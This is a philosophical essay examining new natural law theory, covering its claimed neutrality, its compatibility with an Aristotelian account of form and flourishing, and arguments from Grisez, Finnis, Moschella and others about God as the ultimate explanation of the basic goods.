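Suppose a woman believes that she is an immaterial soul and that her body is a vehicle she will one day leave behind. She goes to the dentist and wears a seat belt, as her neighbours do. But she values her health as a driver values a working car, so she does not regard life as a basic good. Grisez and colleagues would answer her with their argument against dualism, which they present as defending a principle people already know rather than proving it. That distinction is fair for people who already see that life is good in itself. The woman does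 not see this, and they would be using metaphysics to change her mind. So for the good of life, even the theory's method is less neutral than it first appears.

### Agreement across worldviews

The best evidence for neutrality is that people with very different beliefs agree about the goods. A Muslim nurse and an atheist nurse on the same ward both think their patients' health is worth protecting, and settling whether God exists would not help them work together better. The theory seems well suited to such cooperation. *Is Contemporary Natural Law Theory a Beneficial Development?* contrasts Finnis and George, who include religion among the goods, with David Braybrooke, whose natural law theory does not invoke God's will, and suggests that readers can choose whichever version suits them.

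In the Journal of Christian Legal Thought's *Natural Law in Education & Practice* (2026), Jeffery Ventrella mentions a suggestion that new natural law theory arose partly to meet John Rawls's demand that citizens not base public policy on comprehensive doctrines that others do not share. That can't explain how the theory began, since Grisez published his article six years before Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It may help explain why the theory later appealed to people who had to argue in public with those who did not share their faith.

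Asla and Paladino (2024) offer a more modest defence in *From Ethical Naturalism to Aquinas’ Notion of Natural Law*. They think that theists and secular naturalists cannot reconcile their views of what nature is, because either something like God exists or it does not. But they think the two sides can set this dispute aside for a time and agree that biology and psychology have an important place in ethics. Setting aside the question of what grounds flourishing does not imply that every answer to it is equally consistent with what the two sides have agreed.

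People can also agree about the goods in spite of their theories. A convinced hedonist might visit her father every week although he no longer recognises her. Neither of them enjoys the visits, and she doesn't expect to feel guilty if she stops, but she thinks they are worth making. A new natural lawyer would agree, and their agreement is evidence that people can know the goods without the right theory of them. It isn't evidence that hedonism is consistent with what she knows, and if anything, her judgment about the visits is a reason for her to doubt hedonism.

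Critics of the school object to its reluctance to start with metaphysics. In a Public Discourse series on natural law ethics, they argue that the revival of natural law cannot mature without a comprehensive metaphysical framework. Oderberg thinks it is reasonable to begin with practical reasoning, but that this is not a sufficient theoretical grounding. *Is Contemporary Natural Law Theory a Beneficial Development?* (2005) predicts that the return of natural law will not last if its defenders fail to define the good correctly. The new natural lawyers still have readers and publish new books, so a theory can evidently survive for some time with this work unfinished.

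The same article makes the stronger claim that natural law theory presupposes a common human nature that people can know at least in part. New natural lawyers agree, and without a common nature it is hard to explain why the goods would be the same for all human beings. So they can't offer the theory to someone who thinks human beings have nothing important in common, though they could still persuade them that their own health matters.

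The theory remains neutral only among people who think the goods fulfil human beings because of the kind of creature they are. A Thomist who thinks God gave human beings their nature could share this view with an atheist who thinks evolution did. The atheist would have to reject the uncaused cause that Grisez, Boyle and Finnis include among their presuppositions, but she could still think the hermit is missing something and refuse to plug into the experience machine.

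## Flourishing as the perfection of the human form

If the goods fulfil human beings because of the kind of creature humans are, Aristotle and Aquinas offer an account of what makes us that kind. They hold that every living thing has a form that makes it the kind of thing it is, and that it flourishes by reaching the perfection of that form. New natural lawyers rarely use this vocabulary when they identify the goods, but their theory may still be compatible with the Aristotelian account of flourishing.

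### Form, matter, capacity and perfection

Aristotelians call the materials that make up an apple tree, such as water, wood and minerals, its matter. A stack of logs from the same tree contains much the same matter, but it doesn't feed itself, heal or grow. The living tree has an organisation that the logs have lost, and Aristotelians call the principle of that organisation its form. The tree constantly gains and loses matter as it takes up water and drops leaves, but it remains the same tree as long as the same form organises whatever matter it has.

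The tree has certain capacities because of its form. Even in January, when it is not flowering, it is able to flower, while the logs can't. Aristotelians say that a thing reaches its perfection when its natural capacities are fully actual, meaning developed and in use. "Perfection" here means completeness, so a tree with a crooked trunk can be perfect if it grows, flowers and sets seed.

A tree's perfection is also different from its usefulness. In *Design and Teleology*, the philosopher Robert Koons points out that a dishwasher's purpose depends on what its designers and users intend, whereas the purpose of an intentional action belongs to the action itself. A living thing is more like the action in this respect. A grower may prefer seedless apples, but a tree that cannot make seed still lacks something.

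An otter feeds and grows as the tree does, and it can also see, feel pain and chase fish. Its single form organises even its digestion for a life of hunting. Some of its capacities need practice; cubs, for example, have to learn to swim.

The same is true of human beings to a much greater degree. A baby is able to learn to talk, a sleeping adult already knows how, and a woman telling a story is using that ability. Aquinas, in passages that Oderberg quotes, says that the rational soul is the proper form of a human being. By "soul" he means the form of a living body, not a ghost inside it. Reason therefore shapes even the activities that people share with other animals, such as eating and mating. People cook, eat together at set times, and decide whom to marry. Aquinas also says that each thing naturally inclines to the activity that suits its form, which matters for how people know the goods.

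### The argument for compatibility

The argument that new natural law theory is compatible with this account of flourishing requires few premises, most of which new natural lawyers already accept.

1. The basic goods are aspects of the fulfilment of human beings.
2. What can fulfil a thing depends on what kind of thing it is.
3. A thing belongs to its kind because of its form.
4. So the basic goods are aspects of the fulfilment of beings with the human form. In other words, they are perfections of that form.
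5. People can see that something is worth pursuing without knowing that it is a perfection of their form.
6. So one can hold both that the basic goods are perfections of the human form and that people know them by practical insight.

Grisez and his colleagues assert premise 1 and use premise 2 in their own argument about God's goodness. Melissa Moschella agrees, writing in an essay for Public Discourse that to flourish as a human being is to flourish with respect to the nature we have. Premise 5 follows from the new natural lawyers' account of practical insight.

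Premise 3 is the one a new natural lawyer could reject. Lisska discusses the philosopher Myles Burnyeat, who argued that Aristotle's account of matter and form stopped being credible after the scientific revolution and "ought to be junked". Lisska answers partly by citing John Haldane, who thinks that philosophers of mind need the account to explain how thought can match its objects. In a 2011 Public Discourse essay, Koons and Matthew O'Brien add that several recent metaphysicians defend the view that some wholes are prior to their parts. Form therefore still has able defenders, though citing them doesn't show that they are right.

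However, the premise requires only that a living thing's organisation is real and explains what the thing does. A botanist who explains the shape of a root by the tree's need for water already assumes something close to this. Someone who thinks that only particles explain anything will reject premise 3, but he could still accept premises 1 and 2 if he has some other account of kinds.

Step 4 holds only for a certain understanding of form. New natural lawyers reject Aristotle's view that human life has a single natural end, but they can accept a form with several capacities, which people develop in different combinations and in unpredictable ways. Such a form limits what people can do without determining what they will do.

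### One fact under two descriptions

In his 2001 book, Murphy defends what he calls the real identity thesis. According to *Natural Law and Practical Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this thesis holds that the states of affairs practical reason grasps as goods to be pursued are the same ones theoretical reason grasps as aspects of human flourishing.

The *Outline of Ch. 1 of Natural Law and Practical Rationality* (2021) describes Murphy's model as a pair of statements such as "I am in the office" and "Daryl Cotton is in the office". When Cotton says the first, the same fact makes both true. But neither logically implies the other, and someone could know one without knowing the other.

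The model also suggests why only one of two such judgments leads to action. A woman in a hospital waiting room sees on a screen that patient 62 should go to room 3, but she stays in her seat until she looks at her ticket and realises that she is patient 62. Similarly, the depressed man who agrees that company completes human beings may see no reason to call anyone.

Lisska cites the philosopher Saul Kripke's view that water is necessarily H2O, because anything that was not H2O would not be water, however much it looked like it. People drank H2O and washed in it for thousands of years before chemists discovered water's composition in the 1780s. Similarly, a girl who sees that friendship is worth having may be seeing a perfection of the human form, although she has never heard the word "form" used in that way.

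Chemists can also use the composition of water to explain how it behaves, for example why salt dissolves in it. Aristotelians want human nature to explain the goods, but in the hospital example neither description explains the other. The water comparison, however, leaves out direction to act, since neither "This is water" nor "This is H2O" is an instruction to drink. The two comparisons are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

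If the fact that friendship is good is the same as the fact that it completes human beings, the second cannot explain the first, because nothing explains itself. Murphy can avoid this difficulty by saying that human nature explains the single fact. Friendship completes human beings because of the capacities they have, and people can learn this either by studying human beings or by seeing the point of having friends.

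New natural lawyers could still accept only part of the thesis, because they hold that practical principles are not true by conforming to something that already exists. So they can't say that "Friendship is to be pursued" is true because friendship completes people. They can make the weaker claim that having friends is a single condition that people can consider either as a fulfilment of their nature or as something to aim at, which is all the compatibility argument needs.

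### Whether the two routes are independent

The *Outline* lists Murphy's reasons for the identity. One is that it is the simpler view. Another is that both judgments are evaluative, since to call a plant or a person flourishing is to say that it is in good condition. The two also have a similar structure, because some functions serve others just as some goods serve others. Finally, the methods are alike, since inclinationists find the goods that make sense of what people pursue, and students of flourishing look for what makes sense of how a creature's parts work. The *Outline* calls these reasons suggestive but not sufficient.

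Reaching the same list of goods by two independent routes would be much better evidence. Astronomers, for example, concluded that the morning star and the evening star were one planet because the separate observations fitted a single path. Murphy proposes a test by which theoretical reason could produce its own list. We imagine a brain fault that prevented someone from having friends, appreciating beauty or making practical judgments, and ask whether we would count it as a serious malfunction. If we would, the activity it prevents is part of human functioning, and so of human flourishing.

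He does not rely on what is usual. If someone had removed every panda's right ear, one-eared pandas would be the norm, but they would not be flourishing.

Sophie Grace Chappell, who wrote the review, doubts that the routes are separate. If biologists measure flourishing by food and offspring, one person's flourishing easily conflicts with another's. The natural answer is that human life also includes art, religion and friendship. But then an account of flourishing has to distinguish good friendships and religious practices from bad ones, which is not a task for zoology. If Chappell is right, the agreement between the lists is less impressive, because both depend on the same judgments about what is good.

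Chappell also objects that some goods have nothing to do with human flourishing. A thriving Amazonian ecology is worth protecting for its own sake, and Christians worship God because God is worthy of it, not because worship makes their lives go well. This is a good objection to the claim that every good to be pursued is an aspect of human flourishing. But the compatibility argument is only about the basic *human* goods, so it holds even if people also have reasons to protect a rainforest that does nothing for them.

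### Whether form is too thin to pick out the goods

A con artist who invents a false identity, remembers every detail of it and notices his victim's doubts uses his intellect with great skill. If perfection means actualising one's capacities, his fraud seems to perfect him.

Moschella presses this point against older natural law theorists in a second Public Discourse essay. She asks how we know that the end of the intellect is knowledge rather than ignorance, sophistry or deception, since all four require an intellect. She answers that we must first grasp the value of truth through practical insight, and only then can we conclude that knowledge fulfils us as intelligent beings.

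Moschella also gives the example of sweat glands, which regulate temperature and whose sweat seems to carry signals about suitable mates. Antiperspirant interferes with both functions, but nobody thinks it wrong to use it, even in a sauna. She concludes that the purposes of bodily systems don't correspond one to one with aspects of human well-being, and that only the end of the whole person matters in itself. She thinks that traditional natural law theorists such as Edward Feser rely on unstated value judgments when they pick out which biological facts matter.

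An Aristotelian can accept that form belongs to the whole animal and not to its glands. On this view, using a capacity perfects a person only if it contributes to a complete human life. That excludes the trickster's fraud if it damages his life as a whole, but to judge whether it does, one has to know what a complete human life includes.

There may be a more theoretical answer to the trickster. Doctors can tell that the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make noise, because the noise would not keep anyone alive. Deceit likewise depends on truth in a way that truth does not depend on deceit. The trickster must know what his victim believes, and his lies work only because people mostly tell the truth. This is a reason to treat knowing as the intellect's basic activity and deceit as a misuse of it.

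Murphy's test gives a similar result. If a head injury left a man unable to say anything he believed false, a doctor might well record this as a symptom, which seems to make lying part of healthy functioning. But the man would also be unable to act in a play or make a joke that depended on a false statement. He has lost control over his speech, and people can have that control without ever deceiving anyone.

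So the form of a thinking animal gives some support to counting knowledge and friendship as goods. It is less clear that anyone could work out from it that skill at chess is worth having for its own sake, or whether pleasure belongs on the list. This doesn't affect the compatibility argument, which allows that people find the goods in another way. It does weaken the claim that form *explains* the goods, because to the extent that the form fits different lists equally well, it doesn't explain why one of them is correct.

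### Whether form ranks the goods

Traditional Thomists think new natural lawyers get more than terminology wrong. In The Josias' *The So-Called "New Natural Law Theory"*, Edmund Waldstein argues that they treat "good" in Aquinas's first principle as a general name for many separate things. On his reading, it refers to one actual good, the final end that draws everything else towards it, and other goods rank according to how they relate to that end. He places the common good of the political community highest among the goods of moral life, and God above it, though lower goods remain necessary.

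If Waldstein is right, the basic goods are not incommensurable. Much of his case, however, rests on how parts relate to wholes and creatures to God. He cites Aquinas, who observes that a hand moves without deliberation to shield the body from a blow and compares it to a citizen who risks death for the state. These arguments concern what human beings belong to, and someone could accept the Aristotelian account of form without accepting them.

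A ranking based on form alone would have to come from the order of a creature's capacities. Some creatures seem to have such an order. Pacific salmon stop feeding, swim upriver, spawn and die, so one could reasonably say that reproduction ranks above survival for them. Perhaps human capacities have an order too, with reason at the top because it makes us human. Aquinas's three levels of inclination, from survival to the truth about God, look like a ranking of this kind.

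The fact that reason is distinctively human doesn't show that its goods are better than the others. Health is also a perfection of the human form, because that form organises a living body. The capacities also serve one another. People need to be alive to learn, and medical knowledge helps keep them alive. The heart and lungs depend on each other in the same way, without either being superior.

Unlike salmon, human beings can decide how to order their lives. One woman gives up a university post to nurse her father, while another moves abroad to finish her research, and each may be living well. A new natural lawyer can say that the human form leaves this order open *because* it is the form of a being that chooses. Murphy holds both that the basic goods are aspects of a flourishing that nature settles and that they are incommensurable, and his theory is evidence that these claims are compatible.

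This does not prove that the goods have no ranking. The drowning child case is still a difficulty, and a Thomist could say that such cases reveal an order that belongs to human nature. The account of form is compatible with either view, so new natural lawyers could accept it without giving up incommensurability.

### Whether a species has a form

Chemists can say what all water has in common, but biologists have no similar formula for human beings. Since Darwin, most have understood a species as a population or line of descent whose members vary and whose typical traits change over time. There was no first human being born to parents of another species. If a form must be an unchanging essence that all and only the members of a species share, human beings may not have one.

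Oderberg answers that essences exist at different levels. Gold is the metal with atomic number 79, a fish is a water-dwelling vertebrate that has gills when mature, and a human being is a rational animal. He thinks each definition is as real as the others, and that people understand most essences only in part. On this view, biologists who trace descent and philosophers who ask what way of life a creature is equipped for are looking for different things.

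This reply implies, though he does not discuss it, that if some distant descendants of crows learned to reason, they would be rational animals too, despite having no recent ancestors in common with us. This seems right for some goods. Knowledge and friendship would presumably be good for them, but marriage might not be, depending on how they raised their young. A creature's goods would then depend more on its way of life than on its ancestry.

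The gradual origin of humanity is not a serious problem for the account, just as there are adults even though nobody can name the day on which a child becomes one. Oderberg's doubts about randomness are less helpful. He suspects that biologists call mutations random only because they have no theory of when mutations occur. Even if he is right, the objection to the account concerns how much the members of a species vary, and they would vary just as much if every mutation were predictable.

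Variation is harder to deal with. Cats as a kind have four legs, even though some have lost one. A three-legged cat lacks something, but a left-handed person does not. Both are unusual, so we can't tell by counting which has a defect. Similarly, biologists can say how unusual it is for a man never to have much wanted company, but not whether this is a defect, like the cat's missing leg, or just a variation, like left-handedness.

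New natural lawyers would say that such a man is missing a real good, as the contented hermit is. An Aristotelian can agree and add that friendship perfects the human form, but she cannot prove this to a doubter by pointing to the species. The objection shows that the comparison with water is imperfect, because no laboratory test can settle whether an activity perfects a human being, as one can settle whether a liquid is water. It probably shows no more than this, and it does not show that human beings have no form.

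### Why insight would match form

If people do not infer the goods from human nature, we need to explain why their insights agree with it. If a man who had never looked at a map of his town drew its streets accurately, everyone would assume that he had walked them, not that he had been lucky.

Aquinas's remark that each thing inclines to the activity that suits its form suggests that human beings have their inclinations because of their form. Their experience of these inclinations is the material for practical insight. A person can then respond to her own nature without having a theory about it, just as people could recognise water before they knew its composition. They could do so because the composition produces the look and feel that they recognised.

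This explains our inclinations better than our insight into the goods, because we still need reason to distinguish urges that point to goods from urges such as cruelty. An Aristotelian can say that reason is one of the capacities that belong to the human form, and that it naturally recognises what fulfils us, as a healthy eye sees colours. That reply is coherent, but it comes close to just restating that our insights are reliable.

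A different explanation is evolutionary. People who saw no point in staying alive or having allies would have left fewer descendants. This explains fairly well why we value life and friendship with neighbours, but it explains poorly why we judge that a stranger's health matters too. It would also explain hostility to outsiders just as well as affection for children. So evolution alone can't explain why insight agrees with flourishing, unless flourishing just means leaving descendants.

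Practical insight may also be part of the human form and not a separate instrument for observing it. The philosopher Michael Thompson has suggested that people might know the norms of their own form of life much as they know what they intend to do, without observing themselves. Someone crossing a road to post a letter, for example, knows her purpose without having to watch what she does. This view would fit the claim by Grisez, Boyle and Finnis that human nature includes practical knowledge. It would not guarantee that any particular insight was true, since people can also deceive themselves about their intentions.

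### How much metaphysics the theory needs

One can hold that new natural law theory permits a metaphysics of form, that this metaphysics best explains the basic goods, or that new natural lawyers need it from the start.

The compatibility argument supports the claim that New Natural Law Theory permits an account of flourishing as the perfection of the human form, as long as that form has several ends. This result is modest, but it counters the objection that the theory excludes Aristotle's account of nature.

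Form is the best explanation only if it does better than a looser idea of human nature, such as a list of capacities that people typically have. One advantage is that it explains why an impairment can be a loss. If a brain injury at birth leaves a girl unable ever to speak, the looser view treats her as an untypical member of the group. On the Aristotelian view, she has the same nature as everyone else, including a capacity that the injury prevents her from developing, so she has suffered a loss. Most people would agree that she has, but they could do so without agreeing about form. The form of a rational animal also does not explain every item on the list of basic goods. It seems to explain reasonably well why human beings have goods of roughly these kinds, but less well why they have exactly these.

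One of several arguments that the metaphysics is required from the start is Harms's claim that, for Aquinas, good is a metaphysical category and means nothing without reference to a nature. But people can refer to a kind without having a theory of it. A child who calls her uncle tall means tall for a person, even if she knows nothing about average heights. In the same way, she can know that friendship is good for people without knowing what a nature is.

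Oderberg's arguments are stronger. He accepts that people know the natural law partly through their inclinations, but insists that this must be knowledge *of human nature*. Otherwise, he says, we could not be sure that different inclinations point to different goods, because the difference might lie only in how we describe them. We also could not tell that health is part of the good of life, or that family is part of the good of friendship.

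These are gaps in the theory, and the shifting lists of basic goods are a sign of them. But theorists of human nature have not closed them. Oderberg puts family under friendship, while Grisez and Finnis came to treat marriage as a separate good, and the definition "rational animal" does not settle which view is right.

Oderberg also argues that inclinations deserve our attention only because they direct us to an order we did not make. A man with a high fever might feel sure that arranging his buttons by size is supremely important. When the fever passes and he learns what caused his conviction, he has good reason to discount it. If we learned that our sense of friendship's value had no more connection with what we are than his conviction had with the real importance of sorting buttons, we ought to doubt it too.

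Anyone who relies on practical insight assumes that it is suited to human beings, and a philosopher who defends it against a determined sceptic has to explain why it is. This is the best reason to think that the theory needs some metaphysics. It does not show that the metaphysics has to come first, because a man can be right to trust his ordinary judgments before he learns how a fever can distort them.

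### Moschella and Koons

In spring 2026, The Journal of Natural Law (2026) published a debate in which Moschella made the case for new natural law theory and Koons the case against it, followed by a response from each. Their earlier writings show how close the two sides have come on the metaphysics, and where they still differ. (Koons has also criticised the school's account of intention, which is a separate dispute.)

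In 2011 Koons and O'Brien accepted that the new natural lawyers had never made ethics wholly independent of nature, and saw much truth in the distinction between how people know the goods and what makes this knowledge true. But they objected that the theory makes inference "a one-way street", because it lets us argue from the goods to our natural capacities but never from our capacities to the goods.

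They gave three examples of inference from facts to values. You hand me certain green pieces of paper, so I owe you twenty dollars. A tree has many wide roots, so it is healthy. Another beer would make me woozy, so drinking it would be intemperate. They thought all three have the same logical form, and that nobody doubts the first two.

The beer example is the only one about how to act, and whether the extra beer is intemperate depends on the circumstances. A surgeon on call would be intemperate to have it. A man at home on a Saturday night with nothing to do the next day might not be, although the beer would make him just as woozy. Koons and O'Brien allow that such inferences presuppose a context, in this case one about human flourishing. But a new natural lawyer will say that this context supplies a practical premise, as in McInerny's argument that Joe ought to diet.

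Moschella gives facts a larger role than the phrase "one-way street" suggests. According to Religion & Liberty's *Reasoning About What We Already Know*, a review of a 2025 collection to which she contributed, she holds that practical reason grasps the goods among the data of nature, biology, metaphysics and our inclinations, without deriving them from those data. In her Public Discourse essays she says that theoretical reason can by itself discover the biological ends of our biological capacities, but not their full human purpose. For example, biologists can learn that sex serves reproduction, but in her view only someone who understands the value of marriage can see that marriage is the natural end of human sexuality.

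Koons has the stronger argument on one point, that we can learn what is good for people by observing them. In the 1940s the psychoanalyst René Spitz compared babies in a foundling home, who were clean and well fed but spent most of the day alone, with babies whose mothers cared for them in a prison nursery. The foundlings fell far behind, and many died. Observers who had thought that hygiene and food were enough learned something about what is good for a child by watching, rather than by reflecting on their own reasons for acting.

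Moschella could reply that the observers already knew that life and friendship were good, and learned only how much a baby needs affection to share in them. That is fair, but the finding also changed how they understood those goods, by showing that a few months of being held and talked to are already part of a human life going well. If discoveries about human nature can deepen practical insight, Moschella has no reason to reject that influence. Koons would still need to explain why the observers judged the babies' condition to be bad and did not merely record it.

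## God as the ultimate explanation of the goods

If friendship is good for human beings because of the kind of creature they are, one can still ask why such creatures exist and why they are directed towards their own good. New natural lawyers answer both questions by appealing to God, but they deny that anyone needs these answers to know that friendship is good.

In his 1980 book, Finnis set out a theory of natural law without raising the question of God's existence, nature or will. He kept God for the last chapter, which he told readers interested only in jurisprudence they could skip. But he pointed out that although physicists can explain how molecules move without mentioning a creator, this doesn't show that there is nothing left to explain. In Church Life Journal's *Human Flourishing, Morality, and God*, an excerpt from her 2025 book, Moschella makes a similar comparison with Newton's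 laws of motion. A physicist's evidence for the laws is sufficient as physics, but it doesn't explain why there is an intelligible physical order at all.

The comparison supports the claim that people can know the goods without knowing what ultimately explains them. It does not show that the goods have an ultimate explanation, or that the explanation is God.

### Grisez's argument of 2001

Grisez argues for God in two stages, one about the existence of things and the other about the guidance that practical principles give.

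1. Everything we know or can imagine depends for its existence on conditions outside itself. What it is does not include the fact that it exists.
2. An explanation of such things has to end in a cause that depends on nothing else.
3. What this cause is must include its existing, so it cannot fail to exist. Grisez calls it the creator.
4. The principles of practical reason guide every person and community towards goods that people have yet to bring about.
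5. Subhuman nature cannot account for guidance towards goods that people grasp by understanding. Experience and theoretical knowledge cannot account for principles about what is still to be realised, and no human action can account for principles that guide every human action.
6. So the guidance has a more-than-human source. We have to think of this source as intelligent, as acting on a plan, and as benevolent, because it guides people towards their own good.
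7. We should posit only as many causes as the facts require, and natural law comes with being human. It is therefore reasonable to identify the source of the guidance with the creator.

An atheist can reject the first stage by saying that the universe, or its most basic laws, simply exists. Grisez would answer that the existence of the universe or its laws still needs explaining, while his own explanation ends in something whose existence doesn't. He accepts that nobody understands what this something is, and says that God does not know or choose, and is not a person, in the senses in which those words apply to creatures. Even "cause" has a new sense here, meaning only whatever explains why contingent things exist.

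This makes it less clear what he establishes by calling the source intelligent and benevolent. He describes it as "quasi-personal" and says that it must be able to direct us to our own good, which is less than most people mean by benevolence.

The main weakness of the second stage is that it works by elimination. Grisez had long argued that nobody can deduce a directive from facts alone, but this logical point does not show that a process without directives could not produce beings who grasp them, just as evolution produced people who can do arithmetic without itself involving any. Grisez could reply that he wants to know why there is anything for practical reason to grasp, not just how people acquired the ability. But an Aristotelian can answer that question without mentioning God, by saying that some things complete a human being and others don't.

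W. H. Marshner criticised the inference from guidance to a guide. In a note to *The True Ultimate End of Human Beings*, Grisez (2008) agreed that Marshner "cogently shows" that the directiveness of practical principles does not by itself establish a free and intelligent creator. Grisez added that he had also relied on his 1975 book, which gave other reasons for thinking the creator is free and intelligent. Given this concession, the argument from guidance is best read as addressed to people who already believe in an intelligent creator. It gives them a reason to regard their own practical insight as part of what the creator intended.

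Alexander Pruss (2019) starts from how well the goods fit together and asks why play should be good in itself. If it is, people can pursue it for its own sake without treating a mere means as an end, and this benefits the other goods too. But these benefits do not make play good in itself. Pruss thinks natural law needs God to explain this fit, because it is good for God to make beings whose basic goods show unity in diversity. This would explain why beings like us exist, with these goods and not others. It would not replace the account on which play is good for such beings because it completes them.

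### Finnis's last chapter

Finnis comes to God through a question about the point of human life. Friends die, communities break up, and the human race will probably come to an end, so someone who fully accepts that friendship and knowledge are good may still wonder whether they have any further point. Finnis argues, much as Grisez does, that things could not exist without an uncaused cause. *God, New Natural Law Theory, and Human Rights* (Tollefsen, 2021) summarises Finnis's chapter as holding that this cause is personal and might have invited human beings into a relationship with it.

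Finnis was more cautious than Grisez about how much philosophy can establish. In 1980 he thought that without revelation nobody could be sure enough that the uncaused cause is a good one could love or a guide one should follow. Grisez thought in 2001 that revelation shows God's benevolence most fully, but that natural law is already evidence of it. Finnis says that if God offers friendship, living reasonably has a further point. Borrowing an image from Plato, he describes it as joining in God's play, which needs no purpose beyond itself.

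Readers have often said that this chapter is detachable from the rest of the book. Murphy argues in *Finnis on Nature, Reason, God* (2007) that they are largely right, given how Finnis presents the theistic explanation. Finnis's case for the goods in the earlier chapters never uses God's existence as a premise.

### Whether rights could exist without God

Some critics object that new natural lawyers have left God out. Tollefsen quotes Fulvio Di Blasi's claim that "There is no role for God in the new natural law theory". Tollefsen answers by separating three questions about human rights. He thinks people can know these rights without reference to God, but that the rights could not exist if God did not. He also doubts that, without God, people would be sufficiently motivated to respect them in the hardest cases.

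In his argument about the existence of rights, Tollefsen says that all human beings have equal rights only if all of them, including newborn babies and people with severe brain injuries, share a nature with a root capacity for reason and free choice. He thinks secular naturalism, the view that the material world is all there is, cannot accommodate such a nature, because naturalists tend to doubt that natures exist and have to say that physical laws determine what any material being does.

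If this is right, it counts against naturalism but not against atheism as such. The philosopher Thomas Nagel is an atheist who thinks materialism cannot account for the mind. An atheist of this kind could accept that human beings have a rational nature and choose freely, but deny that anyone gave them that nature. To rule this out, Tollefsen would need something like Grisez's argument that contingent things require a creator.

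He also thinks that a false theory of human nature can keep people from knowing what they otherwise could. One of his examples is James Griffin, a prominent defender of human rights who denies that young children have them. A new natural lawyer will think Griffin's theory has kept him from an insight available to any parent. But many atheists also reject Griffin's conclusion.

### Whether doing right is worth it

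Moschella discusses Dostoyevsky's question of whether everything is permitted if there is no God. She answers no, because practical reason directs people to their own flourishing and that of others, and this is enough to make moral norms binding. But she thinks morality also depends on God in a sense, since nothing would exist without him.

Grisez used the word "obligation" more strictly in 2001. On his account, a person first grasps that something is to be done, then becomes aware of a source of this guidance, and only then realises that the source binds her. An atheist who sees that she ought not to cheat a customer would have a complete reason not to, but would not fully understand what binds her. For Moschella, what the atheist has already counts as obligation, and belief in God deepens it. Someone who believes that moral norms come from a benevolent God has more reason to trust them.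 She is accountable to God even when no one else will ever know, and she has a reason to be grateful. Moschella compares this to a woman who takes special care of a necklace because her husband gave it to her.

Moschella's deeper worry is that doing right may achieve nothing. In July 1941 the priest Maximilian Kolbe offered to die in place of another Auschwitz prisoner, Franciszek Gajowniczek, who had a wife and children. Kolbe had no duty to do this and could not know whether it would help. Gajowniczek survived and was reunited with his wife, but a bombardment had killed both his sons. Few choices have such high stakes, but many depend on things the person choosing cannot control, as a teacher's work depends partly on whether the pupils make an effort.

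Her harder example is a political leader in a just war who could probably end it by bombing civilians, saving many lives on both sides. Refusing might look selfish, as if he cared more about his own integrity than about those lives. Moschella replies that integrity consists in respecting every human good, including the lives of the people he would bomb. She admits this may seem intangible compared with an estimate of the lives saved. If he believes in God, he can also think that his relationship with God is at stake and that God knows better than he does how to promote human good. Reason alone supports only a vague hope that his refusal will do some good. Moschella thinks the Christian promise of the Kingdom of God, a community in which people will flourish in every way, makes this hope sure.

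Tollefsen agrees and warns against treating the Kingdom as a prize for obedience. If the reward had no inner connection with what people did, God could waive the rules. On the new natural lawyers' view, good actions already contribute to the life that the Kingdom completes.

In ordinary cases, belief in God could motivate someone who already knows what is right, such as a tired father who knows he should get up to feed the baby. The leader, however, doubts whether refusing *is* right. A believer can tell him that wrongdoing never really promotes human flourishing, whatever the estimated consequences. An atheist who thinks the leader should refuse must admit that more people may die as a result and that nothing will ever make up for their deaths. That position is coherent, and Kantians have long defended it, but it is harder to accept.

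### God alone, or a community with God

Aquinas held that human beings find their ultimate end in God alone and reach it by seeing God's essence (the beatific vision). As Grisez summarises the argument, perfect happiness must satisfy desire completely. The will's object is goodness without restriction, and every created thing has only a share of goodness, so only God can satisfy the will completely.

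Grisez rejected the premise that an ultimate end must leave nothing to be desired. Aquinas concludes from this premise that nobody can will two ultimate ends at once, and in 2001 Grisez attacked the premise by offering four counterexamples to that conclusion. They include a boy of eleven who hopes for heaven and plays baseball for fun without connecting the two, and a politician who lives for both power and sexual pleasure.

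MacDonald (2001), in *Aquinas's Ultimate Ends*, replied that the examples were irrelevant. According to Grisez's later report, MacDonald took the single end to be something general, such as happiness or a life complete in goodness. Aquinas distinguishes the idea of the ultimate end, which everyone shares, from the things in which people hope to find it, such as riches or pleasure. The boy and the politician each seek several such things, but each still has a single ultimate end, which is to live well.

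In 2008 Grisez answered by citing Aquinas's text. Aquinas's example in that article is the glutton, whose end is the pleasures of the belly, and he says that people who seek happiness in four things treat the four as one complete good. Both remarks concern definite ends, which is good evidence against MacDonald's reading. But other commentators persuaded Grisez that Aquinas could deal with three of the four examples in the same way, by saying that the politician's single end is the combination of power and pleasure.

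Grisez kept the example of venial sin, a minor sin that in Catholic teaching does not end a person's friendship with God. Miriam has organised her life around doing God's will. Her twin sister confides that she has had an abortion, and when their mother asks what is wrong, Miriam writes back that she doesn't know. She lies to protect her relationship with her sister, thinking that God won't be pleased but that it is only a small sin. She can't be lying for God's sake, since she believes that it displeases him. Aquinas can't say that her end combines God and the relationship, since he thinks that someone in her position still has God as her ultimate end. Grisez concludes that she has two ultimate ends.

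This depends on what "ultimate" means. Miriam's reasons for lying stop at her relationship with her sister, but she does not suppose that the relationship would satisfy her every desire. A Thomist can say that she loves a real good in a disordered way without making it her ultimate end in Aquinas's sense. Grisez would then ask what her ultimate end is, since Aquinas holds that everyone always acts for one. On Aquinas's account, she still refers what she loves to God by habit, but this hardly explains how God could be her reason for doing something she thinks God dislikes.

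Grisez's argument about the body is easier to assess because it doesn't require settling what sin involves. Aquinas says that a soul that sees God is perfectly happy before the resurrection, but that regaining its body adds to the "well-being" of its happiness. Grisez objects that nothing can add to a happiness that is already perfect. A Thomist might reply that complete joy can overflow, as when someone delighted by good news wants to tell her friends. But Aquinas also approvingly quotes Augustine's suggestion that souls without bodies see God less perfectly, perhaps because they naturally desire their bodies, which would mean they still have something to desire.

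Grisez's alternative is "integral communal fulfillment", which means God's goodness together with the flourishing of created persons in all their basic goods. It would include intelligent extraterrestrials if humans could cooperate with them or affect them. Christians know this end as the Kingdom, and Grisez thinks that its members will go on desiring, acting and becoming happier forever. The Kingdom includes the vision of God, which is a gift that nobody can achieve by acting.

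This also changed Grisez's ethics. Earlier he, Boyle and Finnis had treated integral human fulfilment as an ideal that good people wish for. Now he held that people should *intend* integral communal fulfilment as a concrete end in every choice, each making a small contribution to it. Tollefsen says that this joins the first principle of morality to the ultimate end, which the older account kept separate.

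### God as one good among others

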